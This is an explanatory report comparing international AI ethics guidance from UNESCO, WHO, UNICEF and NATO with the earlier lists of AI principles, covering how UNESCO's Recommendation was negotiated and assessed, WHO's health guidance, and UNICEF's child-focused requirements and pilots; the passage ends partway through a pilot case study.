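# International AI ethics guidance from UNESCO, WHO, UNICEF and NATO, 2020 to 2022

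## What had the AI principles of 2016 to 2019 left undone?

Between 2020 and 2022, four international bodies published legally non-binding guidance on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). UNICEF, the United Nations (UN) agency for children, wrote about AI that affects children. The World Health Organization (WHO) covered medicine and public health, and NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, covered defence. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, produced the broadest text, a Recommendation that spans eleven policy areas.

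Before UNESCO, WHO, UNICEF and NATO issued their guidance, companies, ministries, universities and campaign groups had written dozens of lists of AI ethics principles, starting in about 2016. An AI ethics principle is a general statement of what AI should respect or achieve, such as transparency or fairness, with no procedure for meeting it. Operational guidance specifies who should do what, and by which procedure or tool, to put a principle into practice. How much of that work remained in 2020 depends on how much the early lists had settled.

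### What the early lists had in common

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) produced the best-known survey of these lists. It was a scoping review, a method for mapping scattered and uneven literature. No database of AI guidelines existed, so they searched in stages and found 84 documents. Four web pages that link to such documents yielded 27. Six Google searches, on phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", added 13 from the first 30 results of each and 15 from a lighter check of results down to the 200th. The team found 17 more in the references of texts they already had and 12 during the analysis, before they stopped on 23 April 2019. Each document came from an institution, referred to AI in its title or description, and expressed a moral preference for some course of action. The team excluded academic papers and laws.

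One researcher then tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 tags, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted these 1,180 into thirteen categories, then merged those into eleven. A year later, *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena 2020) repeated the analysis for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, with 116 documents and the same eleven categories.

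| Principle | Examples of what the coders counted under it | Of 84 documents (2019) | Of 116 documents (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | explainability, disclosure | 73 | 101 |
| Justice and fairness | non-discrimination, redress, access | 68 | 97 |
| Non-maleficence | safety, security, prevention of harm | 60 | 84 |
| Responsibility | accountability, liability | 60 | 79 |
| Privacy | personal information | 47 | 74 |
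| Beneficence | well-being, common good | 41 | 58 |
| Freedom and autonomy | consent, choice | 34 | 48 |
| Trust | trustworthiness | 28 | 41 |
| Sustainability | environment, energy | 14 | 20 |
| Dignity | dignity | 13 | 20 |
| Solidarity | social security, cohesion | 6 | 10 |

No principle appeared in every document, but the first five appeared in more than half. Later writers usually cite this convergence. The ranking was nearly the same in both counts, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the second team started partly from the first team's list, though it left out intergovernmental bodies.

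Private companies wrote 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies 18. Authorship was lopsided by country. Issuers in the United States accounted for 21 documents and issuers in the United Kingdom for 13, together more than a third, while no African or South American country had a document of its own. Language could explain part of this, because the team read only English, German, French, Italian and Greek and would have missed a Brazilian guideline in Portuguese. But Ienca and Vayena added Spanish and Dutch and still found nothing from either continent, although China, Russia and Mexico now appeared. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), a review by a team based mostly in Brazil, also covered Portuguese, Spanish and Chinese, and most of its 200 documents still came from Western Europe and North America. So the gap looks real, though its exact size is unknown.

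### One word, several duties

Jobin and colleagues thought the convergence was fairly shallow. The issuers disagreed about what each of the eleven principles meant, why it mattered, which issues or people it applied to, and how to carry it out.

Transparency, the most popular of the eleven principles, can mean several different things. Suppose a welfare office buys software that picks out benefit claims for a fraud check, and promises that the system will be transparent. If transparency means explainability, the developer has to supply a system whose results an expert can trace back to their causes. If it means open code, the developer has to publish the source code, which few claimants could read. It could also mean that the office has to tell claimants that it uses AI and what data goes in, or that it has to let an outside auditor inspect the system. Jobin and colleagues found versions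 of all four in the documents they reviewed, along with calls to disclose a system's limitations, the sums invested in AI and the name of whoever is responsible. The office could do only one of these things and still claim to follow a principle that almost everyone endorses.

Each group tended to interpret transparency in the way it was best placed to supply or to demand of others. Ienca and Vayena found that private companies tended to reduce it to technical explainability, while data protection authorities preferred audits. Governments and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) more often meant rules on people's conduct, such as a ban on conflicts of interest between AI companies and the bodies that oversee them.

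Other principles had the same problem. Some issuers placed responsibility on developers, others on designers or on "industry" as a whole, and a few asked whether the AI itself should be held accountable. On privacy, Corrêa and colleagues cite a contrast from an earlier review of 36 documents by Fjeld and colleagues. A Chinese white paper of 2018 treated it as acceptable for AI to gather information beyond what people had consented to give, while an Indian discussion paper called for the public to learn enough about data collection to consent properly.

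Principles could also conflict with each other. A developer who wants to remove bias may need larger and more varied datasets, which is hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data. Jobin and colleagues found no agreed way to resolve such conflicts or to decide which principle takes priority.

### What a count of mentions misses

Guidelines of this kind are grey literature, meaning reports and web pages that scholarly databases do not index, so another team using the same protocol would probably find a somewhat different set. The results also depend on how each review defines its categories. Fjeld and colleagues found fairness in all 36 of their documents, while the Zurich review found it in 81 per cent, a difference presumably due as much to selection and coding as to the issuers' beliefs. Counting mentions gives a passing phrase the same weight as a chapter.

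In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) tried to fix that last problem. They scored 112 English-language documents from 2016 to mid-2019 on 25 topics, giving 0 if a topic was absent, 1 for a minor mention and 2 for substantive treatment. They also scored how open each document's drafting had been and how closely its authors had engaged with actual law. The most prominent topics were much the same as in other reviews, but the sectors differed. Public bodies covered 16.6 of the 25 topics on average, NGOs 15.5 and private organisations 12. About three-quarters of the public documents were drafted with at least some outside participation, compared with about a quarter of the private ones. More than half of the public documents discussed in detail how a particular law applied to AI, against roughly one in five private ones.

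Length may explain some of this, as Schiff and colleagues acknowledge, because the private documents averaged 14 pages and the public ones 39. A company may also see little reason to discuss unemployment in a statement for its customers. Perhaps more telling, Schiff and colleagues could not measure whether each organisation proposed to monitor or evaluate its own commitments, or who would do so. They had considered recording this, but found some of the aspects they had in mind largely absent or too hard to code reliably. Hagendorff's smaller review, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), suggests a similar gap, since only 9 per cent of its documents included technical means of implementing the principles, according to Corrêa and colleagues.

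### Can principles work without institutions?

The lists of AI principles had come to resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice), and the resemblance lent them credibility. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that the four principles work in medicine because of surrounding conditions that AI development lacks.

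Doctors share an aim with their patients and have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first. A developer at a private company has no equivalent of the patient, and the company owes its fiduciary duty to its shareholders. The medical profession has also turned a long record of failures into specific obligations. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. The profession has methods for getting from a principle to a decision, such as ethics committees and precedents. Doctors also face sanctions such as losing their licence to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional body can generally carry on working.

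Without these supports, Mittelstadt argues, each developer decides alone what "fair" requires, and a company can improve its reputation just by signing a code. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the day-to-day decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of codes in other fields found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour by itself. Codes reduced such behaviour only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

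Hospitals face commercial pressure too, and private firms develop many new drugs, but Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation keeps those pressures from overriding the patient. This seems right, but it means that much of the contrast between the two professions is a contrast between the laws that govern them, and legislators can change laws faster than a profession can build up a history. Mittelstadt's own remedies partly reflect this. They include independent ethical audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

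Defenders of principles answer that agreement on aims has to come before rules. Yilma's *From Principles to Process* (2025) describes some AI principles as a "temporary way station" to law. The European Union's expert group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in 2019, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Ienca and Vayena likewise read the five shared principles as priorities for binding rules, but insist that voluntary texts cannot replace such rules. Principles may also shape a profession's habits before any rules exist. For example, "do no harm" influences which options a doctor will consider, even though it doesn't settle particular cases.

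The European sequence is suggestive but does not establish causation, and Yilma finds few comparable laws outside Europe. Britain issued a white paper with non-binding guidance, and about a dozen African countries adopted AI strategies. But the two camps are closer than they first appear. Mittelstadt would call the principled approach a success if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear duties towards users. They differ on whether agreement on principles brings that framework nearer or gives companies and governments a reason to delay it.

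### From the OECD to the four later texts

In May 2019, a month after the Zurich search closed, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted a Recommendation on AI. Its 36 members and six other states signed up to five principles for trustworthy AI and five policy recommendations to governments. In June the G20, the group of major economies that includes China, India and Russia, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. (Corrêa and colleagues list the OECD text among the 84 documents, but it was adopted too late to be one of them.) These were the first AI principles with broad backing from governments, but they were still general.

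The OECD text and the four that followed are soft law, meaning rules or guidance that states or organisations agree on but that are not legally binding. Soft law can still influence decisions, sometimes about as much as legislation does. But a government can adopt such a text without using the tools that come with it, or use the tools without changing any AI system.

| Issuer | Membership | Date | Addressees | Legal form |
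|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICEF | None of its own; it answers to the UN General Assembly (193 states) | Draft September 2020, second version November 2021 | Governments and businesses | Agency guidance, with no vote by states |
| WHO | 194 states | June 2021 | Health ministries, developers, health-care providers | Expert guidance, with no vote by states |
| NATO | 30 states in 2021 | October 2021 | Member states and NATO itself | Political commitment by member governments |
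| UNESCO | 193 states in 2021 | Mandate November 2019, adoption 23 November 2021 | Chiefly member states, also developers and users of AI | Non-binding Recommendation that member states adopted |

The WHO, UNICEF and NATO documents are what Yilma would call domain-specific. Principles for a single field can give people in it more precise direction, but they may become outdated faster as the technology changes. UNESCO kept the general scope of the earlier lists and added detail by policy area. Its members also included the African and South American states missing from the early maps of AI principles.

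"Second wave" is only a convenient label for the period from 2020 to 2022, which overlaps with the earlier one. UNESCO's member states commissioned their text in November 2019, two months after the Zurich review came out in a journal, and UNICEF had a draft ready within another year. In 2020, Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, instead described three waves. Philosophers led the first with principles, computer scientists led the second with technical fixes for bias, and the third was concerned with justice and power.

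## What does UNESCO's Recommendation ask of states, and have they acted on it?

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) has 141 numbered paragraphs, and more than half of them describe policies for governments. Its values and principles are similar to those in the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected. It differs in its section on policy areas, where nearly every paragraph lists something for "Member States" to do.

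| Part | Paragraphs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Four values | 13–24 | Human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| Ten principles | 25–47 | Proportionality; safety and security; fairness; sustainability; privacy; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility; awareness and literacy; adaptive governance with many stakeholders |
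| Eleven policy areas | 48–130 | Ethical impact assessment; governance; data; development and international cooperation; environment; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; health and social well-being |
| Monitoring and evaluation | 131–134 | How states should check their own policies, and what help UNESCO can give |

The Recommendation addresses governments as both regulators and users of AI. It also covers "AI actors", meaning anyone involved in at least one stage of the AI system life cycle, from the researcher to the end user. But UNESCO has no direct authority over companies, so much of what they should do depends on governments requiring or encouraging it.

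### From a principle to a decision

Under paragraphs 25 and 26, on proportionality, the welfare office that buys software to pick out benefit claims for a fraud check should justify using AI at all. The AI method it chooses should suit a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim requires. The method must not violate human rights, and it should rest on rigorous science. If checking a random sample of claims caught as much fraud, the software would be hard to justify, however accurate it was.

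Paragraphs 50 to 53 set out a procedure for applying this test, called the ethical impact assessment (EIA). Governments should pass rules on how public authorities carry one out. The office would work out who could lose from the software, paying particular attention to marginalised people, and would also consider labour rights and the environment. If the software could put human rights at risk, it should be tested broadly before release, in real-world conditions if needed. Outsiders should review the system, and the public should be able to see the assessment "where appropriate". Monitoring should continue for as long as the office uses the software.

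Paragraph 57 has the firmest instruction. Public authorities should assess existing systems as well as proposed ones. They should ask whether AI is appropriate, then which method is appropriate, and whether its use would violate the state's human rights obligations. If it would, the state should prohibit that use. An assessment can therefore lead an authority not to buy software, or to switch off software it already has.

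The Recommendation also narrows what the office could mean by transparency. Under paragraph 38, claimants should be told when AI informed a decision about them. They should also be able to get the reasons and put their case to a designated member of staff who can correct the decision. Paragraph 39 reserves publishing the source code for serious threats to human rights, and even then transparency only "may" require it.

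Much still depends on the office's judgement, though. The assessment in paragraph 57 is a self-assessment, and the text sets no threshold for "proportional". Where principles conflict, paragraph 11 calls for a "contextual assessment" that respects human rights. That rules out some answers, but it doesn't settle whether an official should collect more personal data to reduce bias.

The Recommendation's wording on responsibility is more definite. Paragraph 36 allows people to rely on AI systems for efficiency but keeps ultimate responsibility with humans. It also says that life-and-death decisions "should not be ceded to AI systems", though the qualifier "as a rule" leaves room for exceptions. Paragraph 68 adds that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves", so a company could not present its software as the party liable for a wrong decision.

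### Does the Recommendation ban social scoring and mass surveillance?

Some accounts, such as Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI*, describe the Recommendation as explicitly banning the use of AI for social scoring (rating people on their general conduct) and mass surveillance.

UNESCO's Recommendation says at the end of paragraph 26 that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". This wording clearly disapproves of both practices but does not ban them. Earlier in the same paragraph, the Recommendation uses the stronger "must not" for violations of human rights. It defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, so a government with face-recognition cameras across a city could maintain that its surveillance was targeted. The clause by which states adopted the whole text also recommends that they apply it "on a voluntary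 basis".

Paragraph 141 makes clear that the Recommendation does not change states' obligations under human rights treaties, so surveillance that breaks such a treaty remains unlawful under it. The Recommendation's added effect is mostly political, because critics can hold a government to words it accepted. Journalists raised the lack of binding force when UNESCO presented the text. Officials replied that member states realise the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021).

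### How states negotiated the text

In March 2020, UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 independent experts, choosing them for geographical balance, and they had a first draft of the Recommendation by May. A public consultation from June to August included online surveys, regional meetings and a deliberation led by two Montreal institutes, Mila and Algora Lab, with 611 participants from more than 54 countries, according to CIDOB's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The experts revised their draft, and UNESCO sent it to governments in September. Forty-eight member states commented in writing.

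UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes the line-by-line negotiation, which took place online in 2021. The first formal week, in April, covered only a small part of the text. Delegates then worked through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs in informal consultations, held on 12 days over three weeks, before a second formal week in June. According to UNESCO, all 193 member states adopted the result by acclamation that November, though only 102 had attended the formal sessions and a quarter had commented in writing.

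The process brought in ideas that were scarce in the earlier lists. Solidarity, for example, was the rarest of the eleven principles in those lists. Paragraph 23 describes every human as part of a greater whole and calls for a "bond of solidarity". Britain asked where this idea came from and was told it came from Ubuntu, the southern African philosophy that a person is a person through other people.

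Three of the disputes affected how much weight the text carries. In one, Russia proposed adding "on a voluntary basis" to the adoption clause. Several states thought this was obvious because the document was non-binding, but they accepted the addition. Delegates then cited the new words as a reason not to weaken the next paragraph, on the role of business, too much.

Governments also disagreed about which entitlements counted as rights. Some wanted to keep to the list in the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The compromise kept privacy as a right but removed the word "right" from the draft's passages on access to information and on being told about algorithmic processing. Under the final text, a benefit claimant "should be fully informed" that AI played a part, which is a weaker basis for a complaint than a right to know.

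Delegates also limited UNESCO's own role. The draft had UNESCO develop tools to assess countries and AI systems, and during the informal consultations states added that it would assist "interested Member States". Russia wanted the tools to be available only "upon request" and objected that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Many others disagreed, saying that "interested" already made participation voluntary. UNESCO therefore has no mandate to assess a country that does not want it, so countries with something to hide can decline.

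The United States left UNESCO in 2018, so it attended these talks as a non-member observer and took no part in adopting the text. It rejoined in July 2023 but announced its third withdrawal two years later, as Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* recounts. In a statement published by Scoop, the State Department objected to UNESCO's "outsized focus" on the UN's development goals and to its admission of Palestine. The United States remains a full member until the exit takes effect on 31 December 2026. Leaving removes no legal duty, since the Recommendation is voluntary, but UNESCO addressed it to member states, and these will again not include the home country of several leading AI developers.

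### Did the final text answer its critics?

The most specific early criticism came from Global Partners Digital (GPD), a London organisation that works on human rights and digital policy. GPD published *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) on 30 April, the last day of the first negotiating session, when the draft could still be changed.

GPD's main worry was the word "ethics". Human rights law already covers most of the harms, such as discrimination and intrusion into private life, and it has a standing that no new ethical framework is likely to match. A separate ethical standard could imply that this law was inadequate, and give governments a vaguer alternative to their existing obligations. Some delegations shared the concern and insisted that human rights law rank above ethics, which would serve as guidance for a fast-changing technology. Under the final preamble, ethical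 standards operate "in full respect of international law". On paper this largely meets the objection, although the same negotiators removed some of the draft's "rights" wording.

The draft that GPD read required a final human decision only "in scenarios that involve life and death decisions". GPD thought this far too narrow because it would miss cases such as criminal sentencing. Paragraph 26 now also covers decisions whose impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", which would presumably include a prison term. But GPD had asked for human determination wherever AI decisions seriously affect a person's rights. The new wording may not go that far, because an office that stops someone's benefits for two months could call that reversible.

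The complaint about length had no visible effect. GPD counted around 100 detailed policy recommendations, with no indication of which mattered most, and warned that impact assessment and human oversight would be overlooked among advice to museums and training for artists. The Recommendation still includes the provisions on museums (paragraph 100) and artists (paragraph 96), and it still sets no order of priority. A ministry with a small staff could work on the easiest items and accurately report that it was implementing the Recommendation.

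### The two tools

To help states decide where to begin, UNESCO offers the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a questionnaire and process for judging how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. The RAM covers a whole country, whereas an EIA covers a single AI system.

A RAM starts when a government agrees to take part. Researchers then collect information on five dimensions of the country: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. The scientific part includes spending on research, research output and the supply of AI specialists. AI experts, data scientists and other groups discuss their priorities and concerns in a national consultation. UNESCO and the government use the results to identify gaps in institutions and regulation, and the process ends in a report with policy recommendations. UNESCO (2025) described this process and findings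 from several countries in a submission to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development.

Chile's assessment found that its ministries lacked clear coordination on data quality and governance, which made it hard for agencies to share information quickly and securely. It linked this to a lack of policies on AI and the environment and to large gaps in knowledge about how the public sector governs technology. Chile also lacked information on how these technologies affected children, women and sexual minorities, which is the kind of information EIAs should produce.

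In May 2024 the Chilean government updated its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. UNESCO presented both as following its recommendations. But the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, much as the European Union's AI Act does, so UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) was probably one influence among several.

Elsewhere, the findings are mostly about the basic conditions for using AI. In South Africa, 15 per cent of people had basic computer skills, against a world average of roughly 44 per cent. Kenya's assessment put internet connectivity at 17 per cent in rural areas and 44 per cent in towns, and the country's nine data centres were mainly in Nairobi. Indonesia was spending 0.2 per cent of its GDP on research and development. Senegal's case is more about the ethics of particular systems, since farming and environmental models trained on data from French-speaking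 cities did not work well in the countryside or in local languages.

A government could have found some of these figures in existing statistics. The RAM's contribution is more likely to be the consultation and a published document listing the gaps. The RAM cannot show whether any particular AI system treats people fairly.

UNESCO published its Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) in 2023 as a questionnaire, mainly for officials who are buying AI systems. It begins with scoping questions, including whether AI is a proportionate answer to the problem, and then covers the Recommendation's principles one at a time. A welfare office, for example, would fill it in before signing a contract and return to it as the software changed. Unlike the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), an EIA can directly influence a purchase, but only if officials complete it while they can still decide not to buy.

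In 2022 the UN's Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of the UN agencies, endorsed ten principles for the ethical use of AI within the UN system. The principles draw on the Recommendation but place no duties on member states.

### How many states have used them?

According to UNESCO, the RAM was "being implemented in over 70 countries" by late 2025, more than a third of its members. This figure includes countries that had only begun the assessment, and UNESCO gave no total for completed ones.

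The funding gives a rough idea of how many countries are involved. The Patrick McGovern Foundation, an American charity, paid for RAMs in 15 countries over three rounds, and the Japanese government paid for them in 24. A European Commission project was piloting both the RAM and the EIA in 18. These projects cover at most 57 countries, and fewer if any country is in more than one. The foundation's latest round includes a comparison of "completed assessments", so some countries had certainly finished, but "over 70" is not a count of finished reports. Because the work depends on donors, when a country gets help may depend as much on who is paying as on how badly it needs the help.

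When states adopted the Recommendation, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, said UNESCO would ask them to "report regularly on their progress and practices", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. The Recommendation itself is less strict. Under paragraph 131, states should monitor their policies "credibly and transparently", and under paragraph 134 they "may wish to consider" an ethics commission or an observatory. It is hard to tell from public sources how many governments have reported or what they said. UNESCO's own 2025 summary of the obstacles countries face relied on the RAMs.

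Governments describe their progress at the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which UNESCO has held since 2022. The fourth forum met in Riyadh from 15 to 17 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026), Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, told the opening session that governance was struggling to keep pace with AI and that the forum would explore how to turn ethical principles into practice. Member states had adopted the Recommendation for much the same purpose almost five years earlier.

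The host's account shows how hard such claims are to assess. According to Xinhua's Arabic-language report (2026), Abdullah Alghamdi, who heads the Saudi Data and AI Authority, listed a personal data protection law from 2021, a set of AI ethics principles from 2022 that he described as consistent with the Recommendation, and, from 2026, a national framework for managing AI risk and a system of AI ethics labels. UNESCO can take little credit for the data law, which dates from the same year as the Recommendation, and the 2022 document is another set of principles. The risk framework and the labels are closer to operational guidance. An independent assessor would need to determine whether they have stopped or changed any AI system, and Alghamdi's authority, which also organised the forum, is not independent.

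## How did WHO and UNICEF adapt AI principles to health and to children?

Health is one of eleven policy areas in UNESCO's Recommendation. WHO's guidance on the subject is more than 70 pages long and includes separate checklists for developers, health ministries and health-care providers. WHO (2021) released it on 28 June 2021, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN agency, reissued it a year later as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022).

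Twenty outside experts in public health, medicine, law, human rights, technology and ethics advised WHO's staff. One of the two co-chairs, Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich, had co-written the 2019 survey of 84 AI guidelines. Goodman, Litewka and colleagues (2023), in *Global health and big data*, trace the work to a consultation in Miami in 2017, followed by an 18-month process that WHO committed to in 2020. Goodman was one of the experts, and three of his co-authors worked for WHO. Governments negotiated UNESCO's text line by line but not WHO's, so they had less chance to dilute WHO's text, but none of them is committed to it.

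The experts settled on six principles. The first is human autonomy, which means that people remain in control of medical decisions. Under the other five, AI should serve people's well-being, their safety and the public interest; its workings should be open and understandable; someone should be accountable for its results; it should include all groups and treat them fairly; and it should be responsive and sustainable. Most of these would fit into the earlier lists, but "responsive" is less familiar. It means that people keep checking whether a tool meets the need they bought it for, and fix the problem or stop using the tool if it doesn't.

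WHO could build on the consent procedures and medical device regulators that many health systems already have. Mittelstadt argues that supports like these make principles work in medicine. WHO also wanted programmers whose software takes over clinical tasks to accept the same ethical obligations as clinicians. But programmers have no medical licence to lose, so in practice these obligations depend on regulators and hospitals.

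### A skin-cancer tool, from design to use

One of WHO's examples of bias is a system that diagnoses skin cancer. If its developer trained it on images of one skin colour, it may miss cancers on another.

Under WHO's guidance, the developer first defines who will use the tool, where, and when they should not use it. Clinicians and patients from those places should take part in the design. The developer then checks how the training images were collected and which groups they underrepresent. A minority group may need to make up a larger share of the images than of the population, so that the tool works equally well for everyone. If the developer cannot mitigate the bias, no one should use the tool.

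WHO wants regulators to require that AI tools be tested prospectively in randomised trials, "not against existing laboratory datasets", with results broad enough to reveal differences by race, gender and age. Regulators may apply looser requirements to some low-risk tools. WHO acknowledges that many poorer countries lack the staff to apply this standard even to drugs and vaccines. Their populations are also among those most likely to be missing from the training data, so their patients have the greatest need for such testing.

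Even a tool that passes may be the wrong purchase. The health ministry should assess its likely impact, compare its cost with that of conventional methods, and share the balance of risks and benefits with the people affected. UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021) reported that WHO had warned against overestimating AI at the expense of the basic investments that universal health coverage requires. For example, a cheap skin-cancer tool could diagnose thousands of people in a district that has no surgeon to treat them. The International Council of Nurses told WHO that some countries had already faced a similar problem with endoscopy and withheld screening because few patients could get surgery.

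In the clinic, the doctor decides whether to use the tool and can overrule it. WHO suggests that software could rank several possibilities instead of giving a single answer, which leaves more of the decision to the doctor. Patients should consent to the use of an algorithm in their diagnosis, and those who refuse should still receive essential care. *Informed consent during clinical care* (2021), a case study in the guidance, adds that doctors should be open about a tool's weaknesses, including known biases. The right to refuse is less useful to patients when a clinic bought the software because it had no dermatologist they could see instead.

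WHO took the idea of "human warranty" from a revision of France's bioethics law. It means supervising the software itself, whereas a doctor who overrules the software on one patient's mole corrects only that result. Clinicians, patients and designers identify the critical points at which people will check the software, both during development and after release, and a regulator or similar authority should validate the work. For the skin-cancer tool, dermatologists might re-examine a sample of its results every month and compare error rates by skin colour.

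If the tool still misses a melanoma, the patient should have prompt access to a remedy, including compensation. WHO wants the process to identify how the manufacturer and the clinician each contributed to the harm. It also suggests collective responsibility, which holds everyone involved in developing and deploying the tool responsible, whatever they intended or could control. This would help a patient who cannot prove who made the mistake. But it could also make a doctor responsible for a flaw in the training data that no doctor could have seen, and some doctors might then avoid useful tools. WHO describes the law in most countries as unsettled and leaves it to health ministries to get their countries' liability rules revised.

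### Criticism and later developments

WHO asked Privacy International, a London campaign group, to review the guidance. In *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance*, the group found the guidance thorough but objected that WHO had not challenged the assumption that AI would make health care more efficient, for which there was little evidence. This objection seems only partly right, because WHO tells ministries to ask whether AI is necessary and criticises governments and companies for using unproven tools during the COVID-19 pandemic. However, WHO's summary also lists many benefits with more confidence than that criticism would suggest.

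Privacy International also argued that ethical guidance cannot replace enforced laws. Goodman and colleagues largely agree, though they were not replying to it. They write that principles "alone do not provide guidance", that legislators need to compel testing, and that programmers and governments still need specific tools.

In January 2024 WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle text, images and other data. A regulator can test the skin-cancer tool because it has one purpose, but a general-purpose chatbot can answer a patient's question about a mole, draft the referral letter and summarise the notes. Its developer may never have offered it as a medical product. WHO warned that these models give false answers and that clinicians may trust them too readily. It recommended, among other measures, that a regulator assess and approve models for health care, and that independent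 audits follow large-scale release, with published results.

Few governments have written the liability rules that WHO called for in 2021. WHO's European office surveyed its 53 member states and published the results in November 2025. Of the 50 that replied, four had a national strategy specifically for AI in health and seven more were preparing one. Nearly two-thirds already used AI to assist diagnosis, but fewer than one in ten had liability standards for AI in health. The region includes many of the world's richer health systems, so the share of countries with such standards is probably no higher worldwide.

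The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025. An official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had observed the expert group behind WHO's 2021 guidance, and a Google employee had presented to it. American companies can still advise WHO, but the FDA will presumably have less influence on WHO's future publications.

### UNICEF's nine requirements

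UNICEF published a draft of its *Policy guidance on AI for children* in September 2020, nine months before WHO's guidance, with funding from Finland's foreign ministry. UNICEF had reviewed 19 national AI strategies and found little on how AI would affect children. Mentions of children's rights were mostly limited to education, health and privacy.

Patients usually encounter medical AI through a clinic, but children encounter AI in toys, video feeds, games and school software, many of which are not meant for them. UNICEF therefore applies its guidance to any system that affects children, and wants AI policies to treat children as the default users. The guidance also covers systems that children may never use themselves, such as an algorithm that decides on a family's housing application.

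UNICEF bases its guidance on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and groups the Convention's rights under three headings. Protection means keeping children from harm, provision means giving them a fair share of AI's benefits, and participation means letting them help shape AI. These rights last until the age of 18. In many countries a 13-year-old can legally consent to data collection, but UNICEF stresses that this does not make the child an adult.

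| Requirement in the 2020 draft | Example of what it involves |
|---|---|
| Support development and well-being | Treat children's well-being as a main measure of a system's quality |
| Ensure inclusion | Involve children, parents and teachers in design |
| Prioritise fairness and non-discrimination | Avoid basing children's medical treatment on adults' data |
| Protect data and privacy | Revisit consent as a child matures |
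| Ensure safety | Assess the effects on children's rights, even when only buying a system |
| Provide transparency, explainability and accountability | Make a system's purpose clear to children and their parents |
| Empower governments and businesses with knowledge | Make sure they know what children's rights are |
| Prepare children for AI | Equip them to contribute to responsible AI later |
| Create an enabling environment | Make it possible for everyone to contribute |

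The requirements on fairness and privacy can conflict. A medical AI system needs data about children to work well for them, but collecting less data protects their privacy better. UNICEF recognises this and asks for data use to be "proportional", which leaves developers with much the same judgement as before. It is firmer on harm, saying that governments and companies should be ready to halt a practice that harms children even if the same system benefits other people.

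UNICEF consulted almost 250 children in nine workshops in Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. Many worried about how much data AI systems collect, though some thought it reasonable to give up privacy to use them. Children in Johannesburg were especially worried about losing jobs to automation, which UNICEF connects with South Africa's high youth unemployment. They also wanted companies to consult children about products that children use, even those meant for adults. The workshops could reveal concerns that adults might miss, but they cannot show how common those concerns are among children generally, since none took place in Asia, for instance.

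The draft came with a roadmap for policymakers and a "development canvas" for software teams. In 2021 UNICEF added AI guides for parents and for teenagers.

### What did the eight pilots show?

UNICEF then asked governments and companies to try out the draft. According to *Pilot testing 'Policy Guidance on AI for Children'*, UNICEF found the eight partners partly through its own network and chose them for their interest in children's rights. They ranged from a Finnish hospital with a mental-health chatbot to an American county that used an algorithm to identify which families of newborns needed support. The pilots are case studies, and nobody compared the partners with similar organisations that did not use the guidance. Enthusiastic partners were also more likely than most to make it work.

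H&M Group, the Swedish fashion retailer, already had a Responsible AI team, nine principles of its own and a checklist of 30 questions for every AI project. UNICEF's *H&M Group case study* describes how staff looked for situations in which children might encounter the company's AI. They found that the checklist did not distinguish children from other vulnerable groups, so they added a question that asks product teams to consider the effects on children and to include measures that protect their rights.

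H&M had no AI products aimed at children, so the new question mainly covers indirect effects. The team expected it to take time to bring every project into the revised process. Although H&M had already planned to review its principles, the case is fairly good evidence that the guidance changed the company's procedure, but it does not show that any product changed.

SomeBuddy, a Finnish start-up, helps children who report online harassment. A child fills in a questionnaire, and software suggests whether the incident fits a type of crime and drafts advice. A lawyer and a social psychologist check every case before the child receives a reply. The company first tried a chatbot for the interview, but children were curious to chat with it and gave hasty answers that did not convey how serious some cases were. The questionnaire gave them more time to explain. SomeBuddy also chose a website over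 an app because many pupils had cheap phones with little memory.

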